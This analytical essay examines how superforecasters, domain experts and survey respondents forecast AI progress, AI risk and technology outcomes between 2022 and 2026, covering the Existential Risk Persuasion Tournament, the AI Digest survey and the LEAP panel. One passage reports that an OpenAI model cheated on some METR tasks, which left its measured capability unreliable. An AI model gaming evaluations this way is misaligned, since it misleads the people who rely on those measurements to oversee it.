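Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, answered the review in 2022 and conceded much of it. They wrote that the company's website had used imprecise language. They had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also had no data comparing a superforecaster market with the analysts' market, because the superforecasters had no market of their own until the fourth season.

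They also doubted that Ignatius had relied on Goldstein's data, because fewer than 20 percent of the 139 questions had closed when his column came out. He may have seen results from the second season, but they did not know. In a remark quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Tetlock said that the project beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30 percent, and that superforecasters beat the project's own market by about the same margin. Tetlock specified that the comparison was with the market, but the origin of the 30 percent figure remains uncertain.

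Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler defended the broader claim indirectly. They cited the company's chief data scientist, who found no statistically significant difference in the fourth season between the superforecasters' market and the formula that had beaten the analysts by 34.7 percent a year earlier. They called this the closest possible comparison of the superforecasters' market with the analysts'. But the two results come from different questions in different years, and a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be substantial.

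Another indirect comparison gives a smaller estimate of the superforecasters' advantage. If the analysts' market was about as accurate as the project's ordinary market, and the superforecasters' market beat the ordinary one by 20 percent in the fourth season, then superforecasters would have beaten the analysts by about 20 percent had both groups traded in markets. This estimate also combines two seasons, and it still compares people chosen for their accuracy with people who were not.

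Ordinary volunteers without access to classified information did about as well as intelligence analysts when both groups used a prediction market, a surprising result that is rarely quoted. Either the classified information was of little use for these questions, or the market captured the analysts' knowledge poorly.

Despite the correction, Atanasov and colleagues still cite Goldstein's paper in their 2024 study for the stronger claim that superforecasters in team polls were more accurate than professional analysts with classified information.

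## Superforecasters and domain experts on AI questions, 2022 to 2025

Superforecasters earned the title by forecasting geopolitical questions, most of which resolved within a few months. In 2022 there was little evidence of how well they would forecast AI several years ahead, or whether they would do better than people who study it. Much of the evidence now comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts answered the same questions and tried to persuade each other.

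The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, held the tournament from June to October 2022. Karger described its design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He and Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey of how likely people thought the main threats to humanity were, but found only scattered estimates, including one philosopher's table of personal forecasts.

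### Four stages of forecasting and debate

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. Everyone estimated the chance that each threat would cause a catastrophe (the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years) or extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. Each person also got a random selection of 45 more concrete questions, for example about AI test scores, and could answer the rest too. The Institute counts 172 questions, while Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, counts 59. The Institute probably counted each date as a separate question.

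Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the mixed teams debated and revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update once more.

The procedure resembles Delphi in its repeated rounds, but participants argued with each other online instead of reading a facilitator's summary. They typically spent dozens of hours on it, and Karger estimates that they wrote more than five million words of explanation. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Hadshar (2023) in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

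Organisers can pay forecasters for accuracy on a question that settles in 2024, but this isn't practical for one that settles in 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and were rewarded for accurately guessing those of the other experts and superforecasters. The organisers also paid prizes for good explanations.

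An expert might believe that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, but guess that the median is 3 percent among AI experts and 0.4 percent among superforecasters. Both guesses would be almost exactly right, so the expert would score well whether or not 10 percent is a sensible estimate. The method relies on the idea that people can best guess what careful people will conclude by weighing the same evidence.

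However, people can also guess a group's forecasts well because they know the group. Hadshar reports that superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts, but that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. People with high reciprocal scores also gave lower estimates of risk, but nobody knows whether people with high scores are more accurate over decades.

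### Who the experts were

The experts were not a representative sample of their fields. The Institute recruited some of them through *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), an open invitation on the forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on preventing AI catastrophes. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Readers quoted these figures from the tournament report in comments on the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). One commenter also noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

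There were also few AI specialists. About 30 estimated the risk from AI, but Hadshar's figures show that only five to nine answered the questions about when advanced AI would arrive, compared with about 30 superforecasters. If similarly few specialists answered the benchmark questions, the "expert" forecast of an AI score comes from a handful of people.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Institute published its analysis in September 2025 and summarised it in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

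Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

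Individual participants did not beat two rules that require no expertise, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extrapolates trends. According to the Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On a question about whether someone will use a nuclear weapon, for example, the no-change rule means always answering "no", so it gives no warning of a year when someone does.

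Taking the median of the 169 participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a forecaster from the middle of the ranking to around the 84th percentile. This improvement was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. On this set of questions, the median did not beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that it did slightly better than the no-change rule.

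### What both groups expected of AI

The overall result was a tie, but results differed greatly between subjects. Three of the AI questions asked how well the best system would do on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The fourth question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

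The table gives the probability, in percent, that each group assigned to the actual outcome. For the benchmarks, that outcome is presumably a score at least as high as the one AI systems achieved.

| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| QuALITY | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

On every question, the experts gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the superforecasters did. But they too thought each outcome less likely than not, and they gave the Olympiad result less than a 10% chance. Combining forecasts could not have corrected this, because a median cancels out errors when some people guess too high and others too low, and here most people in both groups guessed too low.

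Forecasts of spending were also too low. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that superforecasters expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the experts as a whole expected $60 million. Some teams argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that large companies were cutting back. Yet OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still running, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the model had cost more than $100 million. Altman's figure may include more than the final training run, but both forecasts were probably out of date before anyone could submit a final answer. Only people inside a few companies could have known this, and subject expertise alone would not have revealed it.

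The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised an earlier contest between 2021 and 2023, with similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, reports that AI experts and skilled forecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Forecasters from the company Hypermind, whom the review calls superforecasters, were furthest off. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters were still forecasting too low. This supports the tournament's ranking, but the evidence is not fully independent because both contests included MATH.

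The groups ranked in the same order on later forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed predictions from the previous 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. The conclusion suits Todd's earlier view, argued in 2025, that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, though Todd also admits to having been too cautious on several questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that forecasts only a year ahead have come much closer on some benchmarks.

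The Institute's finding that superforecasters did worst on AI is more credible because Tetlock helped discover superforecasters, and any bias from allegiance would probably have made them look better.

### Climate technology went the other way

Both groups were too optimistic about two climate technologies. They underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air.

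| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen, dollars per kilogram | 7.50 | 4.50 | 3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The superforecasters were closer on both questions, but their carbon capture forecast was still 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The no-change rule would have been almost exactly right, because the world's plants were already capturing about 0.01 million tonnes a year in 2022.

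The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on all six questions. That made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. AI experts may understand AI's prospects better than climate experts understand hydrogen's. Or people who devote their careers to a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, while superforecasters, who have done well by assuming that most things change slowly, tend to expect too little. In that case, which group is more accurate would depend on how fast the technology moves. Six questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

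### Four questions with one cause

The four AI outcomes were linked because they all depended on general-purpose language models getting better. That depended on companies spending much more on computing and finding better ways to train models to reason step by step. If progress had stalled in 2023, the scores on all three benchmarks would probably have been lower and no system would have won Olympiad gold in 2025. The superforecasters would have looked accurate on all four questions.

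Suppose first that the four outcomes were independent. The chance that all four would happen is then the product of their separate probabilities, which is about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' numbers and 1 in 500 on the experts'. What happened was therefore about 65 times as likely on the experts' view, and someone who initially thought the two views equally likely would end up about 98 percent confident in the experts'.

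If the four outcomes were really one event, so that knowing one would settle the others, they would provide no more evidence than a single question. The experts' probability of the outcome was 2.2 times the superforecasters' on QuALITY, 2.3 times on MATH, 3.5 times on MMLU and 3.7 times on the Olympiad. The same undecided person would therefore end up between 68 and 79 percent confident in the experts' view, depending on the question used.

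The truth lies between the two cases, probably nearer the second. Under the formula for correlated forecasts, four questions provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones if their correlation is 0.5, and 1.2 if it is 0.8. The Olympiad result may add the most evidence because it came after the benchmark results and the Olympiad required long written proofs, which none of the benchmarks tested.

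So the results only moderately favour the experts' forecasts of AI progress between 2022 and 2025, and they are weaker evidence that experts forecast AI better in general. Steinhardt's contest and Todd's review add more questions, but the same surge in AI progress drove those answers too. Anyone who always predicted rapid progress would have beaten the superforecasters in all three comparisons, without knowing much about AI. None of the three covers a period in which AI progress slowed down, when always predicting rapid progress would have been less accurate.

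### Why near-term accuracy did not predict views on 2100

Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed most about the distant future. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and human extinction at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 percent. Their forecasts did not converge after four months of discussion, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

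The Institute hoped that near-term results would help show whose long-term views deserved more weight. But the correlations between participants' near-term accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Part of the explanation may be that 38 questions are a poor measure of skill. In the intelligence tournament, ordinary forecasters' rankings in one season correlated at only 0.38 with their rankings in the next. If the accuracy scores here were about as noisy, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and views on risk would show up as about 0.12 (0.2 times the square root of 0.38). With 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about plus or minus 0.15, so the Institute could not have distinguished 0.12 from zero. Many of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI, and someone who is good at forecasting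 the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into AI risk.

A larger test might still have found nothing, because the people most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to the near-term questions. When two groups make the same forecast, its outcome cannot show which group is right about something else. Experts and superforecasters did differ on the benchmarks, but they were not divided by how worried they were about AI.

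Karger and colleagues suspect that people reason less carefully about distant dates because they are less likely to be proved wrong. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were. This fits their explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that these participants may sincerely believe AI will develop at an ordinary pace for a few years and become dangerous decades later.

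The Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement more closely in a later project with 22 people, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it. At the start, the concerned group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. The participants said how much their estimates would change if particular events happened by 2030. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that even finding out whether the most informative of these events had happened would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

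The concerned and sceptical groups disagreed mostly about how soon AI would become dangerous, more than about the pace of AI progress. Both groups thought there was about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar odds of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, 40 percent among the concerned and 30 percent among the sceptics.

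The 2022 tournament's follow-up survey points in the same direction. When asked to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and AI experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. So even if superforecasters accepted that they had been badly wrong about the speed of progress, their estimate would only rise from about a ninth of the experts' to a sixth.

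The long-run forecasts are also unstable, which makes them hard to interpret. In the same survey, AI experts gave a 15 percent chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, but only a 5 percent chance that this would happen by 2100. The second figure should not be lower than the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, giving 3.8 percent by 2070 and 3 percent by 2100. Members of the public changed their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million when the Institute asked for odds instead of percentages. One of its employees thought tournament participants would be less affected, but the Institute had not tested this.

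More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly a human's range of abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and AI experts 9 percent, but only five of the experts answered.

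## Forecasts of AI progress during 2025

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast AI two or three years ahead. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast only the next year. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

AI Digest recruited the respondents through its newsletter, the social network X and the organisers' own contacts. Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers and found that 73 percent of respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80 percent of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

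The organisers had their own views on AI progress. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve rapidly, and about half of the questions concern skills that matter to that scenario. Lifland also decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. Most of the outcomes are published numbers, so there is limited room for bias in resolving the questions.

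### Five benchmarks

Five questions asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong engineer's solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld uses everyday computer tasks. FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

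During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored much higher on two of the benchmarks. The table gives those scores in brackets.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

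On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points. A forecast that scores would stay at o3's level would have been off by 30. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat this kind of no-change forecast.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact partly by luck. The median forecast among people who answered before the o3 announcement was about 30 points too low, and o3 had already exceeded it by the end of December. The median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. The 40 percent forecast is the median of the two groups pooled together, and it would have been lower if more people had answered early.

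The RE-Bench forecast was also less clearly accurate than it looks. The score of 1.13 comes from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks two other leading models might have done better if anyone had tested them. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are hard to compare. Epoch AI raised the final OSWorld result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing its analysis, which doubled the forecast's error.

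The forecasts failed most clearly on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Some respondents wrote that the tasks were hard but did not extend the trend in past scores. Others expected companies not to publish high scores. The organisers also listed the best score as 35 percent, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, to 62 percent. The same gain from 45 percent would have given 72 percent and halved the error.

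The five benchmarks, like the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, were not independent tests. If the correlation between benchmarks is 0.5, the five together provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent questions.

### Risk ratings and public concern

Respondents did worse on the questions about AI's effects. Four of these were about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and 65 percent for the rating of how well models can act on their own, and both rose. The median respondent gave only a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, but it did. The fourth question could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category, persuasion.

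The three median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. The average is 0.14 without the weapons question, which also has the most doubtful resolution. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May the organisers said they would not be able to resolve the question. They later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2, a model from the end of the year, seemed to meet the original standard of giving people with basic training meaningful help in making a weapon. Epoch AI says respondents had doubted that models would be able to do this.

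Respondents, who follow AI for a living or as a hobby, overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2024 about 0.4 percent named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2 percent, and the result was about 0.6 percent. The no-change rule would have given 0.4 percent, which is much closer.

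### The revenue forecast, step by step

Respondents' largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The organisers had told them that the starting figure was $4.7 billion. That was out of date, since most of it was OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Going from $4.7 billion to $16 billion means growth of 3.4 times. By the end of 2024, OpenAI was actually at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. Many respondents who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple each year. Tripling the corrected figure gives

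3 × $6.4 billion = $19.2 billion

which is still $11 billion short, because revenue grew 4.8 times.

The two mistakes contributed about equally. The true starting figure was 1.36 times the one respondents saw, and the true growth was 1.4 times what the median forecast implied, so the result was about 1.9 times the forecast (1.36 × 1.4).

A misreading of the question explains less. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, predicted $17 billion and admitted on the blog Planned Obsolescence to misreading the question as asking for total revenue for the year. But Cotra probably got the number by multiplying the starting figure, which was annualised, so the misreading would have made no difference.

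Extrapolating a trend requires a current starting figure and a growth rate that holds. A careful forecaster can check the starting figure, but the growth rate is harder to get right. Respondents who said revenue would triple had good grounds, because OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had tripled in 2024 (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The extrapolation failed because growth sped up.

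Such errors matter less for benchmarks, because no score can pass 100 percent. But this limit can also mislead forecasters. Some expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach about 90 percent, because benchmark scores tend to approach the limit quickly once they start to climb, but the top score was 80.9 percent. Revenue has no such limit, so an error in the growth rate compounds. If a forecaster expects a company's revenue to triple every year and it grows 4.8 times a year instead, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year, 2.6 after two and about 4 after three.

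About a third of respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. On the benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of the ranges contained it, so they were about as wide as they should have been. On revenue, only 58 percent did, so those ranges were too narrow.

A separate group made the same mistake about revenue. On Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which asked the same questions, eight people gave a combined revenue forecast of $16.3 billion. Fifteen people expected 65.7 percent on FrontierMath, which was 25 points too high. These groups are far too small to show much about Metaculus, but the revenue forecast suggests that the error was not peculiar to the AI Digest respondents.

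### Why the survey cannot settle who forecasts best

Comparing these results with those of the 2022 tournament doesn't show that young AI enthusiasts forecast AI better than superforecasters or senior experts. The two groups forecast different benchmarks over different periods, and the same misjudgement of the growth rate causes a much larger error over three years than over one.

The forecasters in the two surveys also had different information. AI Digest respondents who answered before the o3 announcement and those who answered after it came from the same population and answered the same question within the same seven weeks, yet their median forecasts for FrontierMath differed by about 40 points. If one announcement matters that much, a gap of more than two years between surveys could easily hide any difference in skill. AI Digest also had no comparison group of superforecasters or members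 of the public.

Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). AI Futures Project writes that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI is on track to reach human level in 2030, the median respondent's date. But since people with later dates forecast the benchmarks about as well, the results give no reason to prefer 2030 to 2040. A person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are little help in predicting when AI will replace workers.

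### Earlier forecasts

Earlier one-year forecasts of AI had gone badly. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the earlier contest that included MATH, paid for forecasts from Hypermind, a company whose forecasters earn money for accuracy. They predicted the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022 they expected 12.7 percent on MATH and 57.1 percent on MMLU. The results were 50.3 percent and 67.5 percent, both above the range that the forecasters had thought 90 percent likely.

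The forecasters came close to predicting progress on a test of video recognition, and they overestimated progress in making image-recognition systems resistant to deliberately misleading pictures. Their MATH forecast was too low only because Google published the 50.3 percent score on the day the question resolved. A day earlier the best score was about 7 percent, so their forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

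*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) scored forecasts for the second year. Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated MMLU scores, although they had an extra month of news compared with Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd. Steinhardt provisionally ranked the 2022 tournament's experts above its superforecasters. The tournament had asked for scores in 2024 and 2030, not 2023, so Steinhardt compared both groups' 2024 forecasts with the Metaculus crowd's newer forecast for that year. This measures agreement with a better-informed crowd, which is only a proxy for accuracy.

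Surveys have also asked AI researchers to forecast much further ahead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports when people who had published at leading AI conferences expected unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this a 50 percent chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In October 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers gave it a 50 percent chance by 2047.

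A jump of 13 years in a little over one year shows how strongly recent news affects these dates, but the wording of the question matters even more. In 2023, answers from respondents asked for the probability for a given year put human-level AI 34 years away, while answers from those asked for the year for a given probability put it 17 years away. When the researchers asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50 percent date moved to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

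Grace and colleagues used both wordings in every survey, so AI scientists probably did come to expect earlier dates, though this doesn't show whether they were right. Their predictions for narrower tasks moved less consistently. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. For 15 of the 18 tasks from 2016, the predicted date was later in the 2023 survey than it was originally.

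### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest can't score its January 2026 survey until the year ends, but several forecasts for 2026 have already been tested. This early evidence is lopsided because a forecast can be shown to be too low at any time, but too high only at the deadline.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted combined revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between $60 billion and $300 billion. OpenAI was approaching $70 billion by late September, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure from a regulatory filing. Together these come to about $150 billion, excluding xAI and with two months of the year left. You and Bye had put OpenAI at just over $40 billion in August, so the companies and their observers may measure revenue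 differently. Even with the August figure, the total exceeds $120 billion.

The forecast was too low for the second year running, but this time the result fell well inside the stated range. An arithmetic error may have contributed. Cotra described $110 billion as roughly five times the previous year's figure, but it is only 3.6 times that figure. A fivefold increase would have given $152 billion.

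Cotra also forecast the time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calculates for each model. The horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. It stood at just under five hours in January. The trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours by December, and Cotra guessed 24 because progress seemed to be speeding up. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra concluded that 24 hours was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

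That was a reasonable update, but it may be impossible to confirm. METR's range for the February model ran from 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks, METR got about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours depending on how it counted the cheating, and it considered none of these figures reliable. A forecast can therefore fail to resolve because models improved beyond what the benchmark can measure.

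Larger groups made the same kind of error over an even shorter period. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

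Superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. Their median forecast for when AI would reach eight hours at that level of reliability was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. Superforecasters' low forecasts in 2022 may have reflected what they knew about AI at the time more than a fixed habit of expecting slow change.

Forecasts of specific achievements have fared better. Cotra gave AI about an 80 percent chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20 percent chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports Cotra's scores as of 13 August. AI systems had clearly done two of the easier tasks, by finishing a Pokémon game and by solving every problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, writing a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether they could plan a child's birthday party,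 and they were close to making a coherent four-minute film. Of the harder tasks, Cotra counted only writing a publishable mathematics paper as done, and only "in spirit"; no AI had organised a wedding.

Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, but the list gives weak support for this. If the forecasts were exactly right and achievements came evenly through the year, about three of the ten would have happened by mid-August, and between two and four had. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. Cotra had two AI models do much of the scoring, and they disagreed about the birthday party and the film.

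Predictions without probabilities are even harder to score. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own forecasts from the year before. It had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard, and it counts this as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on one ranking of web-development skill in July. The report acknowledges that this was not an overall lead. The grade would have been the same whether a forecaster had given the prediction a 90 percent chance or a 30 percent chance.

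## Forecasts that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem

Someone forecasting a benchmark score or a company's revenue can start from last year's figure, but someone forecasting an event that has never happened has to decide which past cases, if any, resemble it. Several hundred people had to do this in 2025, when they forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven very hard mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, with a $1 million prize for a solution to each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, and AI systems had solved none.

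### The panel, and a mistake in its first report

Most of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute that ran the 2022 tournament started in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and gave written reasons for their forecasts.

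Murphy and colleagues asked a panel of experts what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of several scenarios for AI progress as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23 percent for "rapid" progress, in which AI can compete with the best human minds, and 28 percent for "slow" progress. The team's first report described these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress by 2030, which the survey had not asked for.

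A predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who is certain that 23 percent will choose "rapid" and 60 percent will choose "moderate" sees no chance that "rapid" will win the vote. Another might see a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23 percent. A reader raised the problem in November 2025, and the blogger titotal explained it in full. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose "rapid".

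The survey gave panelists a figure of 2 percent for the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, taken from an early version of an economics paper. The later version implied about 4.1 percent. The median expert forecast 18 percent for 2030, which is nine times the first figure but only about four times the second. Nobody can tell what the experts would have forecast if they had seen the correct figure. The AI Digest survey had the same problem with its revenue figure.

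### What forecasters expected in 2025

The Millennium question asked for probabilities, so the first mistake does not affect it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the problems by each of three dates. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The table shows how widely the experts' answers varied, in percent.

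| By the end of | Lowest quarter gave at most | Median | Highest quarter gave at least | Highest tenth gave at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 44.5 |
| 2030 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 65 |
| 2040 | 30 | 60 | 81 | 95 |

Superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same median forecasts for 2030, unlike on the AI questions in 2022. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with one panelist, reports medians of 20.4 percent for experts and 20.5 percent for superforecasters.

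Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. They also cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Panelists with low forecasts replied that a gifted teenager can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

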